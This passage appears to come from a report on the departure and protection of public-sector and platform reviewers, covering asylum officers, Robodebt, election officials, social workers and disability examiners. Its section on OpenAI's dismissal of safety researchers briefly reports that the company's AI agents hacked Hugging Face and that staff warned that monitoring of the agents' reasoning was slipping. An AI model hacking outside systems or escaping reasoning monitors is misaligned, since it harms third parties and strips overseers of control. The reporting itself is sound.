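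The dispute came back under President Biden. In 2023 his administration introduced a rule that barred most non-Mexican migrants at the southern border from asylum unless they had booked an appointment through a government app, obtained advance permission to travel, or could show that another country on their way had refused them asylum. The rule had narrow exceptions, such as for a medical emergency. National Citizenship and Immigration Services Council 119 (2023) objected that officers had to decide whether the bar applied before asking whether the person had a good claim. An officer could therefore have to find an applicant ineligible despite believing her whole account.

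The union had raised its concerns while the rule was still a proposal. Government Executive reported in *Federal Asylum Officers Blast New Biden Rule* that USCIS leaders told staff at a town hall they could follow the guidance or find a new job. Managers reportedly said they understood the concerns. In its court brief that October, Council 119 complained that the government had ignored its objections, as it had with earlier policies.

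### Border agents as asylum interviewers

In June 2019 the government began a pilot in which Border Patrol agents conducted credible fear screenings, which only USCIS officers had done before. According to BuzzFeed News' *Under Trump's New Project, Border Patrol Agents Have Approved Fewer Than Half*, the agents passed 47% of applicants in nearly 2,000 screenings, while the usual rate for asylum officers was over 80%. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the applicants each group interviewed. However, one asylum officer told BuzzFeed News that the agents thought their job was to catch liars, when the purpose of a screening is to find out whether someone might have a claim.

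The agents also had less training than asylum officers, though accounts differ on how much less. The officer in The Intercept said agents got as little as two weeks, compared with at least ten for asylum officers. The border agency said agents got five weeks, in addition to the Border Patrol academy. A border official told CBS News that USCIS reviewed the agents' decisions (*Border Patrol agents to screen migrant families for "credible fear"*).

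The evidence does not establish that the government brought in border agents to get around objecting officers. A Department of Homeland Security record published by American Oversight, a watchdog group, traces the pilot to a presidential memorandum of 29 April 2019. That was more than three months before Stephens refused, although officers in his office had already objected at their first training session.

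The agencies attributed the pilot to rising arrivals, which is plausible. A federal audit found that asylum screenings had more than doubled since fiscal 2014, to nearly 120,000 in fiscal 2019 (Government Executive, 2020). USCIS was missing its deadlines in 30% of cases. The American Immigration Council requested records to find out why the pilot was created, and obtained a July 2019 agreement to train 60 agents. The government withheld hundreds of pages that might have explained the decision, so the motive remains uncertain.

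In August 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) temporarily barred border agents from conducting the screenings, in a case about a later agreement from January 2020. Judge Richard Leon found that the agents had substantially less training than asylum officers and that using them probably violated immigration law. He called the government's claim that their training was adequate "Poppycock!", according to JURIST's *Federal judge blocks Customs and Border Patrol from screening asylum seekers* (2020). The court paused the case in 2022 at the request of both sides, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *A.B. v. Morgan*.

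### Robodebt

Staff who objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme turned out to be right about the law. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not explain a mismatch, the department could spread the annual income evenly over the year and demand repayment on that basis. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 every fortnight, even when she truthfully reported no earnings, so the department concludes that she owes it money.

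The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the first objections to late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 still treated new legislation as unnecessary.

Front-line staff objected once they saw the results. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 to explain how the process was producing false debts. The scheme continued, and she left the department later that year. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped the practice. When Carney's term ended that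 year, the government did not reappoint him, which looks bad but does not establish that his rulings were the reason.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging had no lawful basis. By then the department had pursued hundreds of thousands of people. These accounts show what happened to particular objectors, but we can't use them to estimate how many other staff left because of the scheme.

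### Should staff have a right to refuse?

Stephens could resign, but he could not refuse the interviews and expect to keep his job. A right to refuse would let staff decline a whole category of decisions on principle and keep their jobs, which is a much bigger concession than letting a reviewer decline a single case.

The best argument for a right to refuse is that officials swear to carry out the law, so an order to break it cannot bind them. Robodebt supports this argument well, because if compliance officers had been free to refuse to raise debts by averaging, the department might have had to confront its legal problem years earlier.

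Remain in Mexico is a harder case. In February 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme conflicted with the immigration statute, on grounds close to those in Stephens's memo. The Supreme Court let the programme continue while the government appealed, and vacated the ruling in 2021 after the Biden administration had suspended the policy. The courts never settled the question, and Stephens had to decide in August 2019, before any of these rulings. A right to refuse only unlawful orders would have left him unsure whether he was protected. Staff in his position might benefit more if managers had to answer legal objections in writing by a fixed date. This requirement would interfere less with the work than a right to refuse, and in both countries it would have put senior officials' answers on record.

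An argument from conscience does not depend on what a court later decides. Stephens believed he was helping to cause serious harm, and forcing someone with that belief to continue risks moral injury. Accommodating objectors is easy when enough colleagues are willing to do the work, as in Los Angeles. In San Francisco there were too few volunteers, so each refusal would have meant more interviews for colleagues who disliked them just as much. A right based on conscience would also have to protect an officer who thought asylum law too generous and refused to approve people who qualified. Anyone who would protect Stephens but not that officer is objecting to particular policies, and would need to defend that objection on its merits.

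When an officer openly refuses a case, another officer can apply the same rule. A right to refuse therefore need not cause the unequal treatment its critics worry about, in which an applicant's fate depends on the beliefs of the officer who gets the file. If Stephens was right that supervisors in San Francisco reversed nearly every favourable decision, who conducted the interview there made little difference to the outcome. Equal treatment is at greater risk when an objector stays and quietly bends the rule, or when the employer brings in interviewers with different training and a different view of the job. The gap between 47% and over 80% in credible fear screenings suggests that the second risk is real, even if part of the gap reflects differences between applicants.

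A more serious objection is that policy should be under democratic control, and voters elected the government, not its employees. Knowles acknowledged to Government Executive that some people would think his members intransigent, since civil servants are supposed to adapt when policies change. He answered that this duty does not cover unlawful instructions and that the dispute "isn't political". The union opposed restrictions under both Trump and Biden, so party loyalty is a poor explanation for its position. However, this also means that the union opposed a kind of restriction that two successive elected governments wanted.

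One person's refusal does not block a decision, though, and the interviews continued without Stephens. The objection would be much stronger if a whole office refused. Robodebt shows that democratic control can also fail when objections do not reach ministers, who could not properly weigh legal advice that was missing from the proposal in front of them. Disputes about whether to act at all, such as the one at OpenAI over police referrals, raise a similar question about which objections reach the people in charge.

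The officer in *The Intercept* had a practical reason not to refuse, since a replacement might be worse. The border agents' lower pass rate makes this fear reasonable, regardless of why they were brought in. But the value of staying depends on how much discretion the job still allows. An officer who can decide borderline cases may protect many people, while one whose supervisor reverses every favourable decision can do little more than interview carefully and leave an accurate record.

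The Los Angeles Times' *New federal rule sends hundreds of thousands of asylum cases* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that lets officers send certain asylum applicants to immigration court without interviewing them. USCIS estimates that the rule could affect up to 444,000 of the more than 1.4 million cases in its backlog. The rule removes much of the reason to stay for officers who remain in the job to give people a fair hearing.

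### How selective exit changes a team

When objectors are more likely to leave than their colleagues, their share of a team can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine a team of 100 officers, 30 of whom object to a new rule. Each year 40% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave, and the employer does not replace them.

| | Objectors | Others | Total | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
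| At the start | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| After one year | 18 | 63 | 81 | 22% |
| After two years | 10.8 | 56.7 | 67.5 | 16% |

The numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages. Opposition would nearly halve because about 19 of the 30 objectors would have left. The attrition rate would also fall, from about 21% in the first year to 18% in the second, because fewer of the people most likely to leave would remain.

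This also weakens the checks inside the team. If one officer decides each case and a randomly chosen colleague reviews it, the chance that at least one of them objects to the rule falls from roughly 51% at the start to about 30% after two years.

New recruits can slow the change or speed it up. If the employer fills the vacancies at the end of the second year with people who object at the original rate of 30%, objectors will make up about 21% of the restored team. If none of the recruits object, the share will be about 11%.

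Something like this may be happening at USCIS, although there are no figures on who has left and why. Michigan Public's *How Trump is remaking one agency to aid his deportation push* (2025) reports that at least 1,300 of its more than 20,000 employees accepted a government-wide resignation offer, and that others left on their own. One refugee officer of nearly a decade called the recent changes the last straw. Many of the others may have left for different reasons, such as being close to retirement, or the workload and pay that British asylum caseworkers also complain about. The administration has also ended the union's contract and advertised for "homeland defenders" to interview immigrants and review applications. USCIS says that about 35,000 people applied and that it has made hundreds of job offers, some to former police officers and veterans. People who answer such an advertisement are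 probably less likely to object to stricter rules than the staff who left.

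## Blame, threats and dismissal

The asylum officers who refused interviews knew they were risking their careers. Reviewers can also suffer for doing the job as instructed, or for an ordinary mistake. Four personal risks affect whether people take such jobs and stay in them: public blame for a wrong decision, legal liability, threats from outsiders and retaliation by the employer. One incident can create several of these risks, but they affect different people.

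### Who bears each risk

In 2020 Tina Barton was the city clerk of Rochester Hills, Michigan. On election night her office sent a file of unofficial absentee votes twice because the first attempt seemed to have failed, and it corrected the tally the next day. According to NPR's *When it comes to election pressure, this year's Georgia or Michigan could* (2026), the chairwoman of the Republican National Committee accused the office of improperly giving votes to Democrats. Barton then received a rush of death threats.

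Officials like Barton, whose names are public, bear more blame than content moderators, whose mistakes people usually attribute to the platform. Blame also depends on which errors people can see. Newspapers will report it if a social worker leaves a child at home and the parents kill him, but few people outside the family court will ever know if she removes a child who would have been safe. Fear of blame therefore gives her a reason to favor removal, and it may deter cautious applicants from taking the job.

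When a reviewer makes a serious mistake, the organisation is usually the one sued, as OpenAI has been over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. US election officials are more exposed personally. *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024* (Ferrer, Thompson and Orey, 2024) notes that some states have introduced civil and criminal penalties for unintentional errors. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reported that federal agents had turned up at election offices and pressed officials to set aside ballots. More than a dozen state and local officials said they were hiring outside lawyers in case the administration demanded sensitive voting records, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*. An investigation can be expensive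 and stressful for an official even if it ends without charges.

People whom strangers can find are more exposed to threats. Some election offices have installed bulletproof glass or panic buttons, and some officials vary their route to work, according to KUNM's *New report finds high turnover rate for election officials in New Mexico* (2026). An official who would accept the danger to herself may still leave to protect her family.

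Employers can retaliate against staff who disagree with their managers or know something the organisation wants to keep private. The effect on staffing is less obvious, because someone who needs the wages may stay and keep quiet. Non-disclosure agreements add to the pressure on many content moderators.

### Turnover among election officials

Ferrer and colleagues tracked 18,644 chief election officials across 6,290 US jurisdictions from 2000 to 2024. They counted turnover when a jurisdiction had a different chief election official than it had four years earlier, so their figures are four-year rates rather than annual ones. Turnover of 41% on this measure corresponds to about 12% a year if officials leave at a steady pace.

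Turnover among election officials rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022. An update by the Bipartisan Policy Center, the think tank behind the research, put it at 40.9% in 2024, according to States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). Parks (2025), in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*, calls this the highest rate in at least 25 years. In jurisdictions with at least 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover rose from 31% in 2018 to nearly 46% in 2024. The share of chief officials with six or more years in the role fell from 60% in 2006 to 47% in 2024.

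Surveys show that many election officials face hostility. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32% said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. Some 52% were concerned about their colleagues' safety, 23% worried about being assaulted at home or at work, and 45% worried about politically motivated investigations. However, only 834 of the 8,760 officials invited responded (just under 10%), and the stated margin of error of 3 points does not account for the possibility that officials with bad experiences were more likely to respond.

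Other surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. A 2022 survey by the Elections and Voting Information Center (EVIC) at Reed College found that about 25% of officials had experienced abuse, harassment or threats in the previous two years. The share was 20% in jurisdictions with fewer than 25,000 residents and 67% in those with more than 250,000. In EVIC's 2024 survey, nearly 70% reported intimidation, about 60% harassment and about 30% threats, according to Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover*. In the same survey, only 22% said they would encourage their own children to go into election administration, down from 41% in 2020. This is indirect evidence about recruitment, but it suggests that the people who know the job best have become less likely to recommend it.

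Part of the case that hostility drives election officials out is that turnover was higher in closely contested counties. Issue One, a group that campaigns for election reform, studied 11 Western states from November 2020 to November 2025. Half of the counties changed their chief election official in that period. The share was 80% in counties where the 2020 presidential margin was 5% or less, and 40% where the margin exceeded 50%. All of Arizona's counties had turnover, as did 65% of Nevada's.

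These comparisons probably overstate the effect of political pressure. Western counties with lopsided election results tend to be small, and small counties had less turnover anyway. Arizona counties, unlike those in the other ten states, usually split the work between two chief officials, and Issue One counted a county as having turnover if either had left. If each official independently had a 50% chance of leaving, 75% of counties would lose at least one, even if the job were no more unpleasant than elsewhere.

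Ferrer and colleagues tested the link more directly by matching their turnover records to EVIC's 2023 survey, which asked officials whether they had faced threats or harassment or knew of someone who had retired because of it. Turnover was similar in places with more and less reported harassment. They don't consider this conclusive, since EVIC had not designed the survey for this purpose. Harassed officials who had already left could not answer it, and their successors might have faced less harassment, which would hide part of any real link. The result is still a good reason to doubt that harassment explains most departures.

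The long-term trend supports the same conclusion. Based on the earlier pattern, Ferrer and colleagues would have expected turnover of about 35% in 2022. Actual turnover was 4 points higher, an excess equal to roughly a tenth of all turnover. If hostility after the 2020 election caused all of that excess, it would account for turnover in about 250 offices nationwide. Most of the increase since 2004 must have other causes, unless earlier hostility also contributed to the trend.

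Age probably explains some of the turnover. In surveys from 2004 to 2008, about 63% of election officials were at least 50, and by 2020 the figure was 74%. Of those aged 65 or over in 2020, 62% had since left, compared with 36% of those aged 50 to 65. The job has also become harder as legislators have changed election law more often and officials have taken on cybersecurity, often without extra staff. Term limits force some officials out. KUNM reported that 91% of New Mexico counties changed their chief election official in five years, and that term limits accounted for 76% of that turnover.

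Elsewhere most departures were voluntary, but that category includes both a planned retirement and the resignation of Lisa Marra, the elections director of Cochise County, Arizona. She left what she called a "physically and emotionally threatening" workplace after the county's supervisors had illegally asked her to release ballots for a hand count. Much of the pressure on her came from the people she worked for. Across Arizona, California and Colorado, 27 of the 47 fixed-term officials who left voluntarily did so before their terms ended. Officials who planned to retire could have waited until then, so these early exits suggest that something else prompted many of them to leave, though it may have been illness or a better job.

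Election offices lost less experience than the turnover figures might suggest. Parks reported that close to 60% of the replacements had already worked in elections. The threat environment seems calmer than in the period after 2020, according to NPR. Yet 53 Western chief officials left in the year after the 2024 election, nearly as many as the 55 who left in the year after the 2020 election. Many officials may leave after a presidential election whatever the level of hostility.

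### Social workers after Baby P

Peter Connelly, first known in the press as "Baby P", died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times in eight months. When the trial of three adults from his household ended in November 2008, *The Sun* campaigned for the dismissal of the social workers and managers involved, and more than a million people signed its petition. Ed Balls, the minister responsible, removed Sharon Shoesmith as Haringey's director of children's services, and the council then dismissed her. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that both had acted unlawfully because they had not given her a fair chance to answer the criticisms. The council also dismissed the boy's social worker and her team manager, who lost their claims for unfair dismissal.

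English councils soon began asking courts much more often to place children in their care. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in family courts, recorded about 6,500 of these care applications in the year to March 2009, about 8,800 the year after, and more than 10,000 in 2011–12.

Fear of being blamed as Haringey was could plausibly explain the rise, since an application moves the decision to a judge. But some of the rise may have been a rebound. In spring 2008, new rules required councils to prepare more before going to court, and the government raised court fees from £150 to several thousand pounds. Both changes probably held down applications before the trial ended. Teachers, doctors and neighbours may also have become quicker to report concerns, and some children may have needed protection all along. When Cafcass studied applications made in the weeks after the verdicts, the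 guardians who represented the children thought most were justified. The increase shows that councils behaved differently, but not that the additional decisions were worse.

Staffing is harder to assess because the Department for Education began its present annual count of children's social workers only in 2013, so no consistent official series runs from before the case to after it. Lord Laming's progress report for the government in March 2009 attributed recruitment and retention difficulties in child protection to low morale, heavy caseloads, poor supervision and inadequate training, most of which existed before the trial.

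Even a clear rise in vacancies could reflect new posts rather than resignations. Suppose a council has 100 social work posts, 10 of them vacant. It creates 10 more to handle the extra court cases and cannot fill them straight away. The vacancy rate rises from 10% to 18% although nobody has resigned. However, the extra cases are one way blame could lead to departures. A social worker who could tolerate the headlines might still leave if decisions her colleagues make out of fear keep adding to her caseload.

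### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the parts of a car that crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

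One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation. They stalled the aircraft and everyone on board died. The pilots did make errors, but Elish argues that "pilot error" leaves out the designers and airlines that had created the conditions that made those errors likely.

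Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested part of the idea in experiments published in 2020, in which participants read about fatal crashes where a human and a machine shared control of the car. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. When only one made a mistake, they blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. The results support Elish's idea when both make mistakes, but are evidence against the stronger claim that people always blame the human.

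Real cases are similarly mixed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had faulted the car's software and Uber's safety culture, but also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. The royal commission on Robodebt, by contrast, aimed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, not at the staff who processed the debts.

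The link to staffing is an inference, because neither Elish's cases nor these experiments measured whether people turn down jobs that would make them accountable without giving them much control. Lack of control would be a sensible reason to turn down such a job. An applicant could ask whether she would have the time and information to disagree with the software, and the power to stop it. If not, her signature may mainly give the organisation somebody to blame.

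### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Part of their work was to keep AI systems open to human checking, though they did not decide individual cases as a moderator does. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute to a news story of 1 September about the design of Astra, the company's latest model. OpenAI began investigating the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security officers saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside safety researcher. A week later the company fired all three.

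OpenAI says the three safety researchers it dismissed broke clear rules on sensitive information. In its first statement, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company accused them of going outside established procedures. Its research leaders later wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces this later statement, in which the leaders also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. They agreed with the researchers that humans must be able to monitor advanced models, and wrote that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of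 Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to an executive's email was not itself a problem. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how the company's AI agents had hacked another firm, Hugging Face. He wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he had permission to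 talk to the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and had removed company secrets from a proposal he shared with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even Balesni was unsure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports him saying that part of him wished it had been just a badly executed investigation by tired and paranoid people.

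The researchers also claim that the dismissals will deter others from speaking up. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that staff would not tell auditors what was really going on. This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, but first-hand testimony would be hard to get because frightened employees don't usually give interviews. Records of how many concerns staff raised internally and how often they spoke to outside assessors, before and after the dismissals, would be better evidence.

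Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this in its agreement with METR, under which employees should share information except in categories such as model architectures. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

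### What protections can do

Four common protections cover different parts of the problem.

| | Public blame | Legal liability | Outside threats | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | None | Pays costs and damages, but cannot prevent criminal punishment | None | None |
| Anonymity | Strong while the name stays secret | Weak, since a court can order disclosure | Strong while the name stays secret | None if managers know who decided |
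| Shared sign-off | Spreads it | Little | Little | Some, if a manager also signed |
| Whistleblower law | None for a mistaken decision | Sometimes covers the disclosure itself | None | Main purpose, though usually after the event |

Indemnity is an employer's promise to pay if somebody sues an employee over her work. Ferrer and colleagues recommend something similar for election officials. They say states should guarantee legal representation against politically motivated lawsuits and investigations, and professional associations should organise free help where states don't. They did not test whether this keeps anyone in the job. To reassure an applicant, the promise would have to be in writing before she starts, cover investigations as well as lawsuits, and continue after she leaves, because otherwise she could lose her cover when her employer decides to blame her.

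Anonymity suits content moderators and disability examiners much better than election officials, many of whom have to put their names on a ballot. Agencies can more realistically keep those officials' home addresses private, which Ferrer and colleagues also recommend, along with money for home security. In other jobs, an agency can put a reference number on a decision and keep the reviewer's name in its own records. The person affected can then appeal, and an auditor can still trace a mistake to the reviewer who made it. But a claimant may reasonably object to losing her income because of a decision by someone she cannot identify.

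Requiring two people to sign a decision spreads responsibility and may catch errors, provided the second person really checks. If each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors, two independent reviewers would together miss 1%. If the second simply agrees with the first in half of the cases, the pair would miss 5.5%, making the safeguard much weaker than it appears. A second signature also does not guarantee protection from blame. Haringey dismissed both the social worker and the manager who supervised her.

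Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually to particular recipients. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Those recipients do not include outside auditors such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

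That burden of proof helps employees, but a dispute like the one at OpenAI could still be hard to resolve. The company would cite its information rules, the employee would cite her warnings, and a court might take years to decide. During that time she would have no salary from the company, and her former colleagues would still have to decide what to tell the auditors.

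## Workload, pay and the loss of experienced staff

US disability examiners apply the same legal definition of disability in every state, but some states keep them far longer than others. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, an average of 4.6% of Vermont's examiners left each year, compared with 62.8% of Montana's. If examiners left mainly because they disagreed with the rules, the two rates should be much closer. Pay, caseloads and management vary widely between states, and may also explain some departures that staff or journalists attribute to conscience or distress.

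*Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025), an audit by the Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General, examined the state agencies that decide claims for SSA. Nationally, examiner attrition ranged from 13% to 25% a year and averaged 19%, compared with an average of 13% for all staff at the agencies.

| Fiscal year | Examiner attrition | Experienced examiners | Initial decisions | Decisions per work year | Average wait |
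|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 6,266 | 2.25 million | 303 | 121 days |
| 2020 | 13% | 6,183 | 1.98 million | 255 | 132 days |
| 2021 | 20% | 5,981 | 1.92 million | 239 | 166 days |
| 2022 | 25% | 5,804 | 1.80 million | 230 | 184 days |
| 2023 | 20% | 5,594 | 1.92 million | 240 | 219 days |
| 2024 | 16% | 6,072 | 2.21 million | 246 | 238 days |

From 2019 to 2023, the number of experienced examiners, roughly those past their first year, fell by 11%. Decisions per work year fell by 21% and the average wait rose by 81%. The number of undecided claims nearly doubled to 1.12 million, even though the agencies received 5% fewer claims. The auditors wrote that the staff losses "coincided" with these changes and also blamed them for delays, but their data cannot establish that the losses caused the delays.

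Productivity fell most in fiscal 2020, when attrition was at its lowest, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming attrition for the decline. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for that year, since the Social Security Advisory Board (2025) notes that claimants had less access to medical care, and therefore to the medical records that examiners need.

SSA actuaries Goss and Stephens (2024) conclude in *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination* that the growing backlog appears to be due to poor retention of examiners. The total number of examiners hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, at just over 7,000, but the number in their first year rose from 296 to 1,340, and trained colleagues had to teach them. If there was one teacher for every three trainees, the number of trained examiners free to decide cases fell by 21%. Decisions of all kinds, including reconsiderations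 and reviews of existing awards, fell by 20%.

Their calculation counts every decision as the work of trained examiners who were not teaching. On that basis, output per examiner rose slightly, from 572 decisions a year to 579. If each trainee decided 150 cases a year, the trained examiners' output would have fallen by about 4%, from 565 to 541, which is much too small a drop to explain the missing decisions.

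However, the number of decisions had already fallen by 19% by 2020. About half of that drop came from having fewer trained examiners available, and the rest came from each examiner deciding fewer cases. Output per trained examiner later recovered, but by then recruits and their trainers made up more of the workforce. The pandemic most likely caused much of the initial fall, and the loss of experience most likely kept the total number of decisions from recovering.

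### Why examiners leave

Managers at ten state agencies, and SSA staff who worked with the agencies, told the auditors that examiners were leaving because of the pay and the difficulty of the work. State personnel departments group similar jobs together to set salaries, and many had grouped examiners with jobs that needed less training. In Alaska, examiners earned as much as 25% less than their counterparts elsewhere, despite the state's high cost of living. The state's agency began trying to get the job reclassified in 2022, and the state was still studying the question in November 2024.

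Vermont had completed this process, and its managers credited their low attrition to the career ladder and higher salaries that followed. But Vermont still lost examiners who found the work too intense. Managers elsewhere said there was far more medical evidence to review than in the past, sometimes thousands of pages for a single claimant.

This evidence comes from employers rather than the people who left. Managers have an obvious reason to blame a salary scale they don't control instead of their own supervision. They may also never hear about a leaver's moral objections, particularly if the leaver needs a reference.

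The state figures give some independent support to the complaint about workload. In the ten states with the highest examiner attrition, agencies averaged 263 decisions per work year, compared with 229 in the ten states with the lowest. Yet claimants waited longer in the high-attrition states, 177 days compared with 150. Agencies under pressure more likely pushed examiners harder, and more of them left, since losing staff is unlikely to have made the remaining examiners more productive. But the comparison does not account for pay, the local job market or the difficulty of the claims.

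None of this rules out moral strain as a reason for leaving. An examiner who hates refusing sick people might put up with it in Vermont, where her salary will rise, but resign in Montana. Better pay could therefore reduce departures without making the work less distressing.

SSA reports faster work since the audit, but there is little public evidence about whether retention has improved. *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Ortis, 2026), a letter from the agency's chief of disability adjudication, claims that initial decisions arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025 and that examiners clear 13% more cases a week. The recruits of 2022 and 2023 would be reaching full productivity by now, but examiners have also had fewer new claims to handle. *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) cites an Urban Institute analysis that found that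 claims fell 7% in the first half of 2025, and reports that SSA removed its claim processing times from its website that June. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not obtain state agency staffing totals for fiscal 2024 or 2025.

### How much experience a team loses

Suppose a team of 100 loses 19% of its staff each year and replaces them. After one year, 81 of the original members remain. If 19% of those leave in the second year, about 66 remain, and everyone else has less than two years' service. With a constant headcount and a constant exit rate *a*, the share of staff with at least *t* years' service is (1 − *a*)^*t*. Attrition among British asylum caseworkers reached 46% in 2022. At that rate, 29% would have at least two years' service.

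The attrition rate matters because a new examiner takes about two years to improve an agency's output. At 19% attrition, there are two experienced people for every newer one. At 46%, newer staff outnumber experienced staff by more than two to one, so there may not be enough experienced people to both teach the recruits and decide the difficult cases.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. Recruits often leave at a higher rate than longer-serving staff, which makes the team more experienced than the formula predicts for the same overall attrition rate. If 46 members of a team of 100 are recruits and 70% of them leave within the year, they account for about 32 of the year's 46 departures. The other 14 come from the 54 longer-serving staff, 26% of whom leave. The table compares this case, and a similar one for examiners, with the formula. The higher first-year rates are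 invented, and the calculation assumes that the employer replaces all leavers at the end of each year.

| Overall attrition | First-year exit rate | Later exit rate | Share with 2+ years | Share with 5+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19% | 19% | 66% | 35% |
| 19% | 40% | 14% | 70% | 44% |
| 46% | 46% | 46% | 29% | 5% |
| 46% | 70% | 26% | 40% | 17% |

A team that loses many people early can therefore have a high attrition rate and still keep a core of long-serving staff. But in the last row, it has to train 46 people to keep 14.

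Survey data on examiners fit the formula fairly well. At 19% attrition, the formula predicts that 34% of examiners have less than two years' service. In a 2022 survey of state agencies cited by the Social Security Advisory Board, the median share was 30.5%, ranging from 4.2% to 82%. A first-year exit rate of 40% would lower the predicted share to 30%, but the stop-start hiring that left agencies with unfilled vacancies could have the same effect. The median also differs from the national share because it weights small and large states equally.

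Rapid growth also reduces the share of experienced staff. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (2026), a summary of a letter to a parliamentary committee, shows that the number of British asylum caseworkers rose from 623 in September 2021 to 2,547 in September 2024. Even if none of the original caseworkers had left, they would have made up less than a quarter of the workforce by 2024.

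### British asylum caseworkers

British asylum caseworkers work for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Independent's *Home Office faces ‘exodus’ of asylum caseworkers* reported the 46% rate in 2023 and put caseworkers' pay at £25,000 to £27,000 a year. Sir Philip Rutnam, formerly the department's most senior official, questioned why people in the second-lowest civil service grade were making life-changing decisions.

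A caseworker whom the newspaper called David described several reasons to leave. The home secretary, Suella Braverman, had complained that caseworkers averaged only one decision a week, but he thought more than two a week was impossible. Documents were often missing, and he had to track down whoever had written a note years earlier. He also said his training had not prepared him to hear accounts of rape and torture. After his first interview with a woman who sobbed as she described her abuse, managers laughed and told him to get used to it.

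David's prediction of an exodus, however, was about the legality of the Illegal Migration Bill. The bill would have required the government to detain and remove many people without considering their asylum claims, which he believed would break international law. A second anonymous official said most civil servants would do unpalatable work "as long as it's lawful". The official also blamed the departures on having too many priorities and on policies that staff could not carry out.

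Their accounts explain why some staff wanted to leave, but the bill cannot explain an attrition rate measured before the government introduced it. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers a 2023 inspection, reports that inspectors had already found in 2021 that pressure to meet targets was affecting morale and attrition. The government had not yet announced its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda.

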